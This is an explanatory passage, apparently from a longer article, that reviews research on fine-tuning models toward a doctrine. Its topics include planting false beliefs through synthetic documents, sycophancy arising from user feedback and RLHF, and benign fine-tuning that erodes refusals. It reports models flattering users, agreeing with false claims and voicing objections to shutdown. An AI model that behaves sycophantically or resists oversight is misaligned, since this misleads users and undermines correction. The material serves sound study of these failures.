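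The model trained on accurate advice in a wellness style kept its maths skills, but it tended to sympathise with deluded users where the original had corrected them. A maker who tested only for general competence would miss this change. The business-advice model pushed back even less, scoring 0.51, though its training data had nothing to do with health. With only 40 prompts, small differences between these scores don't mean much, but a fall from 0.74 to 0.51 is large.

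### Where the effect is weaker

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and got much smaller shifts. Right-leaning economics moved it by −0.039 and left-leaning economics by +0.087. The balanced data moved it by −0.060, further to the right than the right-leaning data did, so on this measure the right-leaning slant seems to have added nothing to the effect of training on economics. The result was clearer in the forced choices, where Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced economics and 21% after right-leaning economics.

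Mixing in neutral data also reduced the effect. The researchers combined the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary ones about programming and everyday tasks, then trained GPT-4.1 again. The leftward shift fell by about half, to +0.10, but remained clear in all ten subjects. The rightward shift almost vanished, averaging −0.02, with a clear change in only two subjects. Graham and colleagues suggest that the right-leaning data lost more of its effect because it ran against the model's existing lean.

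This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that 2% political data was enough. But their political examples were more explicit, and there were five times as many. Llama-2 was also a much weaker model. A group that wants to keep its doctrine from spreading could reasonably add neutral examples, but would still have to test the result.

The researchers list several limits of their study. They chose the test topics by hand, so they could have missed shifts on other topics. The models that judged the answers may have political leanings. The experiments covered only two contrasts, left against right and science against pseudoscience, and tried only one remedy. They also used only standard fine-tuning on models that answer without reasoning first. Most leading models now reason before they answer, and it is unclear whether they would shift as much.

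### Why a narrow stance might spread

Graham and colleagues favor the explanation that the model infers what kind of person would write the training data, then answers other questions as that person would. Pretraining makes this plausible, because a model predicts the next word of a web page better if it can infer whether the writer is a libertarian economist or a yoga teacher. Its weights therefore come to reflect which opinions, tastes and turns of phrase tend to go together.

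A simplified version of the idea treats the model's answer as a mixture of what different writers would say:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(writer) × P(answer | question, writer)

The sum includes every kind of writer the model can imitate. Training on economics answers could change what each writer would say about economics, or it could raise the probability of the writers who already give such answers. In the second case, the model's views on prisons and schools change too.

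Weak hints about an author can add up quickly. Suppose that each answer in the training set is 1.5 times as likely to come from a conservative as from a progressive. One answer is almost no evidence of who wrote it, but twenty, if they are independent, favour a conservative author by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Fine-tuning doesn't do this calculation, but shifting the model towards conservative writers in general would lower the loss on every example at once. Graham and colleagues cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. That research found that the broad change was easier for a model to learn than a narrow one.

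The models' odd combinations of views also fit this explanation. The right-leaning economics model went along with race science when a prompt sounded academic, but resisted conspiracy theories. The pseudoscience model agreed with attacks on mainstream opinion from both the left and the right. A third model, trained on the opinions of a classical-music snob, gave conservative answers about gender and somewhat left-leaning ones about the environment. Each combination resembles the views of a recognisable type of person, which probably wouldn't happen if training had only moved the models left or right.

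Still, this evidence comes from reading the models' answers. Graham and colleagues did not look for the imagined writer inside the weights, and they say the cause of the effect remains unknown. They cite a study that found "general political neurons", parts of a network that link political topics. Such links could spread a stance without anything like an imagined author. Word association might explain the starboard result, and a general loss of caution might explain some of the extreme answers. All of these could be happening at once.

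If the explanation is right, some doctrines will have less predictable effects than others. Both socialists and free-market economists have admired the land tax, so 200 answers in favour of it might pull a model towards either socialist or free-market views. The tone of the Single Tax Society's pamphlets, and their passing remarks about landlords or bureaucrats, could matter more than the tax.

### How deep a planted belief goes

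Graham and colleagues measured how a model answers questions, but not whether its new views hold up when someone argues against them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this for individual false facts, using a method called synthetic-document training.

With this method, a language model first writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and scientific papers, all written as if a false claim were true. The researchers then train another model on these documents as in pretraining, so the claim appears as background knowledge and never as the answer to a question. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, plus 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Training on rewordings of a single text gave a shallower belief than training on varied documents.

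This takes more effort than writing a few hundred answers, but it is affordable. If each text had 500 tokens, generating the 40,000 documents with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $500 at Tinker's current prices, and training Qwen3-8B on them and the web pages would add about $18. Slocum and colleagues mostly used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which would cost more to train.

They planted 24 false claims of four kinds:

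- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Events the model could already have read about, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Technical claims that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

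Then they tried to talk the models out of these beliefs. They told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They showed it a text containing the claim and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four rounds, pointing out contradictions.

The models mostly kept believing the plausible claims through all of this, and some tried to persuade Claude of their beliefs. Reasoning for longer didn't correct them either. The researchers trained a version of Qwen, a model that reasons before it answers, to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. In one case it noted that the common advice is 350°F, compared the two temperatures and chose 450°F.

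Claims that contradict basic knowledge were much more fragile. The model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training had evidently added the new law without removing the old one, and the wording of the request determined which the model used.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes while reading them. An ordinary probe classed most of the planted claims as true, but not the most blatant falsehoods. A stricter probe, trained to catch planted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the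 probe may have learned to recognize some quirk of the artificial documents.

Most doctrines contain several kinds of claims. A story about what the Single Tax Society's founder said at a meeting in 1911 resembles the golf example, and a model trained on it would probably keep affirming it under questioning. A claim that the Earth is flat, or only a few thousand years old, is more like the law of gravity. A model trained to affirm it might do so whenever someone asks directly, then contradict it while checking an essay on geology. The statement that land belongs to everyone is a moral view that no well-known fact refutes, so a model might adopt it easily. But Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and they acknowledge that systems of belief and values may behave differently.

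Anyone suspicious of a custom model could ask it to find factual errors in its makers' literature. This may reveal more than asking whether the doctrine is true, but it works best on blatant errors, which most readers could spot without help. The trained models usually found nothing wrong with plausible false claims.

### When a prompt is enough

The Single Tax Society may not need to train a model. Graham and colleagues found that putting five right-leaning example answers in GPT-4.1's system prompt moved its answers to new economics questions by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning. Five left-leaning examples moved them by +0.17, compared with +0.24 for fine-tuning. A group that only wants a chatbot to argue its case on its own subject gets most of the effect of fine-tuning from a prompt.

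On other subjects, the left-leaning examples moved the model much more than the right-leaning ones. Although the prompt instructed the model to keep the same perspective and values on all topics, the right-leaning examples moved it by only about −0.01 on average. The left-leaning examples moved it by about +0.15, roughly three-quarters as far as fine-tuning did. Part of that shift may have had little to do with the examples, since five answers from the classical-music snob also moved the model to the left, by about 0.11. Prompting GPT-4.1 to show its values may mostly bring out the ones it already has.

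Graham and colleagues recommend this kind of prompt as a low-resource way to preview what fine-tuning will do. The prompt might well have reassured someone preparing the right-leaning economics data, but their fine-tuned model would then have moved well to the right on criminal justice. Makers often want a doctrine to stay on its own subject, though, and in that case the prompt is the better tool and takes fewer resources.

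An instruction can change a model's behavior more than training does. Graham and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to claim that it was conscious with an unaltered copy told to pretend that it was. They tested both models for 20 related attitudes, such as wanting more autonomy or objecting to being shut down. On average, the fine-tuned model expressed them 31.5% of the time and the pretending one 82.3%. But instructions to play a character don't always work so well. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to be an economist who values market efficiency, it adopted the dry tone more readily than the political views.

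The clearest advantage of training over prompting is that a trained model can keep the belief when challenged. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts for each false claim, making each as convincing as possible, and used the best one. The prompted model applied the claim in related tasks about as well as the trained model did, but often dropped the claim when someone argued against it or told the model to think for itself.

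Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when the unaltered Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Its internal calculations also pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" while it processed the claim. Mentioning the source helps chatbot users, since "according to the information I was given" is a fair warning.

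Sutradhar and Roger wanted to remove that habit, because researchers who test models for safety sometimes need a model to believe something untrue, such as that nobody is testing it. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, and put the relevant fact in a marked space in front of each document. Then they filled the space with a fact the model had never seen. They counted the model as believing the fact only if it acted on it without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000.

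This blurs the line between prompting and training. Someone could train such a model once, then change what it treats as true by editing a line of text. So far the method has worked only for single facts on small models, and nobody seems to have tried it with a whole doctrine. The model also yields to pushback, though less than one that is only prompted. When users asked whether it was sure and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the false fact more often than models trained on that fact alone. For now, a group that needs its chatbot to keep endorsing a doctrine under persistent challenge would still do better to train it on the doctrine itself.

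## How a model learns to agree with its user

If training rewards agreement, a model can come to affirm its maker's beliefs even when nobody puts a doctrine into the training data. Suppose a member of the Single Tax Society believes that every recession began with land speculation. She chats with a model about this for months, marks the answers she likes, and fine-tunes a copy on them, without writing any economics herself. The tuned model affirms her view of recessions, and it may also affirm her views on unrelated subjects, such as her diet or her family.

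### From ratings to training data

After each answer, the user clicks a thumbs-up, saves the answer, or asks again until she gets one she prefers. Software collects these reactions into a training set, and fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer she liked. She then chats with the tuned model, and her reactions to its answers become the next training set.

The simplest way to use the reactions is to keep the answers she liked and train the model to copy them. Say the original model agrees with her about recessions 20% of the time, and otherwise points out that the 2020 recession began with a pandemic. She saves 70% of the agreeing answers and 30% of the corrections. The share of agreeing answers in the saved set is then

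(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

A model that copied this set perfectly would agree with her 37% of the time. If she kept saving answers at the same rates, agreement would rise to 58% after a second round and 76% after a third. This could happen even if she never asked for flattery and saved some corrections in every round.

The other common way is to collect preference pairs, in which a person chooses the better of two answers. AI companies use the same kind of data to train chat models. Some train a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on the pairs without a reward model.

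### What a 70% preference does

Preference training usually assumes that each answer has a score, called its reward, and that people's choices depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the member prefers the agreeing answer 70% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training then looks for a model that maximises

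average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to this problem, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(β × reward) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With only two possible answers, this becomes

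new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × (0.7 / 0.3)^β

| Original model agrees | After training, β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

With β = 1, training has the same effect as one round of saving answers in the earlier example. Harder training makes the model favor the agreeing answer much more strongly than the member did. She chose it 70% of the time, but a model that started at 20% can end up giving it 95% of the time.

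The bottom row is more reassuring, because a model that almost never agreed before training has few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues make this point about models that are confident of the facts. A loop like the member's would probably increase a model's agreement with her theory of recessions more than its agreement with a claim that the Earth is flat.

### Do people prefer agreement?

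The 70% figure is invented, but Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found a real bias in 2023. After accounting for truthfulness and other qualities, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, Shapira and colleagues report. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting replies had it on the rest. When the researchers sampled many replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

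*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), a Meta study, also suggests that the bias is modest. The researchers used an AI grader to examine three large collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The user was often right, so agreeing was appropriate.

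The results varied with who was rating, though. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. The annotators in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2 points.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the question also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. The conjecture seems plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It would apply to a personal model, which has only one rater. The single-taxer writes every question and judges every answer, so no one who doubts her theory rates the answers.

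An AI judge can rate answers instead of a person, but its instructions can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained on the 20 sets of rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on rules that favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it.

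### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy at scale began with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

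OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

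Adding a new reward signal can teach a model to agree with its user even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a correction 0.5 more reward than an agreeing answer, while users' clicks give the agreeing answer 0.85 more. If the clicks count for half as much as the primary signal, the correction earns 0.5 − 0.425 = 0.075 more reward overall. If they count equally, the agreeing answer earns 0.35 more.

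OpenAI launched the update after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before launch, and it gave more weight to the evaluations and the user trial. The trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both measured whether people liked the answers. Someone who tunes a model on her own ratings and then judges the result by how much she likes it has no other check.

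OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the clicks.

### Training for warmth

A model can become more sycophantic even when nobody rates its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion weights to sound friendlier. They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer tone. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less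 reliable* (2025).

The researchers then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Afterwards they were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The rise was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest in trivia, at 4.9. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.)

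Friendliness increased errors most when users were sad or mistaken. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals' when users mentioned feeling sad, 11 points higher when they stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when they expressed both a false belief and an emotion. The difference shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed deference or admiration towards the model. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

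To test whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't explain the errors, though the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. A system prompt asking the models to be warm also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently.

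A church or support group that wants a gentle chatbot could run into the same problem. As with the wellness-style food-safety model, the group might not notice, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of maths and general knowledge. The one exception was the smallest model, which did worse on general knowledge.

### Training on one's own chats

The member of the Single Tax Society might skip the ratings and fine-tune a model on her whole chat history. A model already agrees with her in those chats, so the new model would learn to do the same.

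Much of that agreement may have come after she objected to an answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested models at different stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, but they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After the same reply, the finished chat models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. When the user replied with a wrong answer, they switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who argues with a chatbot until it agrees and then saves the final answer is therefore collecting examples of a model yielding to objections.

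Her old chatbot may also have had notes about her, which many assistants keep and add to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before the user's question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1, so newer models may be less prone to this. If her exported chats leave out the profile, training on them would teach the new model to give the same agreeable answers without it.

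Training a model to copy example answers seems to be enough to make it sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three families of open models through each stage of their training. Once the models had learned to copy example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

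This doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause. Other companies' models wrote many of the example answers, and they had already been through preference training, so they may have passed on their agreeableness through those answers. The single-taxer's old chatbot would pass on its agreeableness through her chats in much the same way.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of training a model on one person's chats. The warmth study suggests that a few thousand answers are enough to make a clear difference. The single-taxer's examples would all come from her, so the model could learn her opinions, a habit of agreeing with the user, or both.

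### Training a model to disagree

The same methods can make a model either less sycophantic or more so. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, questions it could answer correctly, then told it in various ways that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

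The training pairs contained almost no arguments with users, but in about half of them the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, reduced the figure to 0.6%.

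Swapping the labels isn't a practical remedy, since it also trains the model to imitate a much weaker model. Removing 60,000 suspicious pairs out of about 260,000 left the model about as sycophantic as before, apparently because the signal was spread thinly through the whole set. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

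Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 and found that preference training made it only 3.3 points more likely to abandon a correct answer. Their users made up to four rounds of rebuttals, ending in citations, while Blank and colleagues used a single short challenge. Under this stronger pressure, the model already gave in about 60% of the time before preference training. Preference training may matter most for how a model handles mild objections. The effect also depends on the data, since both teams found that preference training made another open model, Tülu 3, slightly less likely to give in.

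A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the recession example, a penalty of 0.85 would exactly cancel the member's preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they haven't trained a model with it. The penalty also requires a way to detect when the user is wrong, so the single-taxer would have to label her own theory of recessions as false or let someone else do it.

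Researchers can also work on the model's internal calculations. A persona vector is a direction in those calculations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy:

persona vector = average activity when the model shows the trait − average activity when it doesn't

Adding the vector while the model answers strengthens the trait, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues built a sycophancy vector for each of their three models and tested it on 20 prompts in which a user held a plausible but mistaken belief. Subtracting the vector lowered OLMo 3's sycophancy score from 27 to 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. The other two models' scores fell by 5 or 6 points, which could be chance with so few prompts.

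The vector doesn't have to come from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector on a Gemma model, and 98% as much on a Qwen model. They introduced no errors on a set of 16 facts, but the paper didn't test whether the models' other abilities suffered.

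Persona vectors can also help during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using them to monitor a model's traits and to keep it from learning unwanted ones. To prevent sycophancy, the trainer adds the sycophancy vector while the model learns from the data. Because the vector already supplies the agreeableness found in the examples, training changes the weights less in that direction. The trainer removes the vector when training ends, which ideally removes most of the agreeableness too.

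The vectors can also help check training data. Yang and colleagues scored samples from each dataset by how strongly they activated the sycophancy vector. Sets of example answers scored highest, especially those written around personas, with named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased". The single-taxer could run the same check on her chats before training, if she had the technical skill. She could also use the vector to make her model more agreeable. When Yang and colleagues added it to SmolLM3, the smallest of their models, the sycophancy score rose from 23 to nearly 50, and the answers stayed almost as coherent as before.

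## Whether safety behaviour survives user fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on its maker's beliefs can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, because its refusals and its views depend on the same weights. Someone who trains a model on 200 answers about land to teach it her theory of recessions would probably expect it to keep refusing to help a stranger forge a deed, but the training can weaken that refusal too. Researchers have measured this side effect since 2023, and their results range from almost no change to a nearly complete loss of refusals, even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

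### Measuring refusals

Researchers usually send the model a list of harmful requests and calculate the harmful-answer rate:

harmful-answer rate = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests sent

Papers often call this the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%, so careful studies also test harmless requests.

The requests come from public test sets. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Other researchers now use it as HEx-PHI. A newer set, SORRY-Bench, has 440 requests in 44 categories, from death threats to unqualified medical advice. One category is the promotion of political beliefs, so a model that the Single Tax Society built to campaign for a land tax could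 count as less safe for campaigning as intended. That category has only 10 requests, though, so it could add at most 2.3 percentage points to the rate.

Another language model usually judges the answers, because a study can produce many thousands of them. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. SORRY-Bench's developers trained a small Mistral model on 2,640 human verdicts to act as the judge. Its agreement with people was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The crudest methods only look for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

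A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how harmful an answer is. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a mother-in-law who had voted for Biden. One model wrote a list of abuse and the other made a vague prediction about the economy, but the judge counted both answers as harmful.

The rate also varies from run to run. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. For the model that varied most, one copy answered 73% of the harmful requests and another answered 82%. Even a single copy can respond differently to the same request, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. When the researchers asked one model to insult Asian students, it scolded the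 user on one try and wrote the insults on another.

Short tests add further uncertainty. If a model answers a share r of n requests, the margin of error is roughly

±2√(r(1 − r)/n)

At a rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for a test with 440 requests and 9 points for one with 80. Comparing two models on the same requests is somewhat more precise, but a small difference may still be due to chance.

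### What harmless training data does

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on popular collections of general instructions, including Alpaca and Dolly, which contain questions such as how to reduce air pollution. Both models became more likely to answer harmful requests, though less so than models trained on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training and never notices that fine-tuning has undone some of it. Most people who build a doctrinal chatbot are in a similar position.

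Studies of newer models have found both larger and smaller effects. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned copies of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on Alpaca. They first gave some of the copies extra safety training, until these refused every request in HEx-PHI. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general, legal, engineering and cybersecurity questions. They tested it with programs that search for wordings that get past a model's refusals, and the original model already failed this harder test 18.8% of the time. The table marks their results "under attack". The last row, from Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, is for a model that takes spoken requests.

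| Model | Harmless training data | Method | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 general examples | Full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 general examples | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 general examples | LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 extra safety examples | 100 general examples | Full fine-tuning | 0% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 extra safety examples | 100 general examples | LoRA | 0% | 11.0% |
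| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 general examples | Full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 general examples | LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, under attack | General examples | LoRA | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, under attack | 500 legal examples | LoRA | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | Spoken questions, worst selection | LoRA | 4.6% | 87.1% |

The jump from 6.2% to 75.4% after 100 examples is alarming, but full fine-tuning also damaged the model's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after those 100 examples, and to 28%, barely better than guessing, after 5,000. Anyone who chatted with that model for a few minutes would probably notice that something was wrong.

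Llama kept nearly all of its knowledge when fine-tuned with LoRA, the cheaper method that a hobbyist is more likely to use. It scored 68% on MMLU after 100 examples and 65% after 5,000. Training on 100 examples didn't weaken the standard model's refusals, but after 5,000 it answered 45% of the harmful requests. Qwen barely changed under the same training.

Extra safety training didn't reliably help. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 256 additional safety examples, its rate of answering harmful requests fell to 0%. LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 24.5%, ten times the standard model's rate after the same fine-tuning. The measured rate also depends on the test. Before any fine-tuning, the standard Llama model answered 6% of the requests in HEx-PHI and 55% of those in StrongReject.

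Pandey and colleagues' increases are too small to mean much. All their percentages are multiples of 1.25, which suggests that they tested 80 requests and that the legal data changed the outcome for only two or three per attack program. They stopped each training run once the loss had fallen to a preset level, and the models' general knowledge hardly changed. Under the same conditions, two sets of openly harmful examples raised the rate to 42.5% and 61.7%. Harmless specialist data clearly has less effect than harmful data, at least with light training.

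Fine-tuning a model through its provider's service may be safer than fine-tuning an open model. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on the same Alpaca and Dolly examples that had made their open models much more compliant with harmful requests. The tuned versions answered fewer harmful requests than the original. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during training or afterwards, but outsiders can't see which.

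Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety behaviour far more than others. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored every example in a dataset for risk, then used LoRA to train separate models on the riskiest 1,000 and the safest 1,000. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on examples from the Dolly dataset, the harmful-answer rate was 79.8% with the riskiest set and 4.7% with the safest. With Alpaca, the figures were 65.8% and 0.4%. A filter for toxic language would pass all these examples, so checking the data for offensive content is a weak safeguard.

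Guo and colleagues had less success choosing safe examples. They used two earlier scoring methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples least likely to interfere with refusals. After full fine-tuning on these, Llama still answered between 53% and 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. The difference from Wang and colleagues' results may come from the scoring methods, but full fine-tuning with large updates could also have cancelled out any benefit of careful selection.

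### Why refusals are fragile

Refusals may depend on a relatively small change to a model's weights. The model learns about poisons and frauds in pretraining, and safety training changes the weights much less. Later training can disrupt that small change and leave the knowledge intact. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from adding random noise to a model's weights. At a certain noise level the model's refusals disappeared, while its ability to follow instructions was declining only slowly.

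Guo and colleagues looked for this thin layer by measuring how sensitive Llama's refusals were to small changes in its weights. The sensitivity was concentrated in a few combinations of weight changes. The strongest combination in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, refusals became 11 times as sensitive in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for science answers.

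They also tracked the model's calculations layer by layer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing a harmful request still grew across the layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Roh and colleagues report a similar pattern in audio models, which still detect harmful content but stop refusing it. They argue that text models lose both abilities, but Guo and colleagues' results contradict this.

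The strongest evidence that a fine-tuned model still knows what to refuse is how easily refusals come back. After a model had trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return its rate of complying with harmful requests to 0%. Making each answer begin with an apology, which doesn't change the weights, lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama copy, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The apology might also make a model decline harmless requests, which the paper's tests of general knowledge wouldn't detect.

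In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers copied the last layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about what caused the change, because the last layer's output almost completely determines the next word, so copying it should transfer the behaviour whatever the cause.

#### Conflict between examples and refusals

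A different explanation concerns the direction in which each training example pushes the weights. If g is the list of how strongly each weight affects the loss, then one small training step changes the loss on refusals by about

change in refusal loss ≈ −learning rate × (g for the example · g for refusals)

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Learning the example strengthens refusals when the total is positive and weakens them when it is negative.

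Guo and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out conflicting examples isn't enough to protect refusals, and so that conflict isn't the only cause of the damage. Choosing the least conflicting examples lowered the rate of unsafe responses in one Llama copy from 83% to 54%, which is still far too high to be safe. For another copy, one of the scoring methods picked examples that did more damage than random ones.

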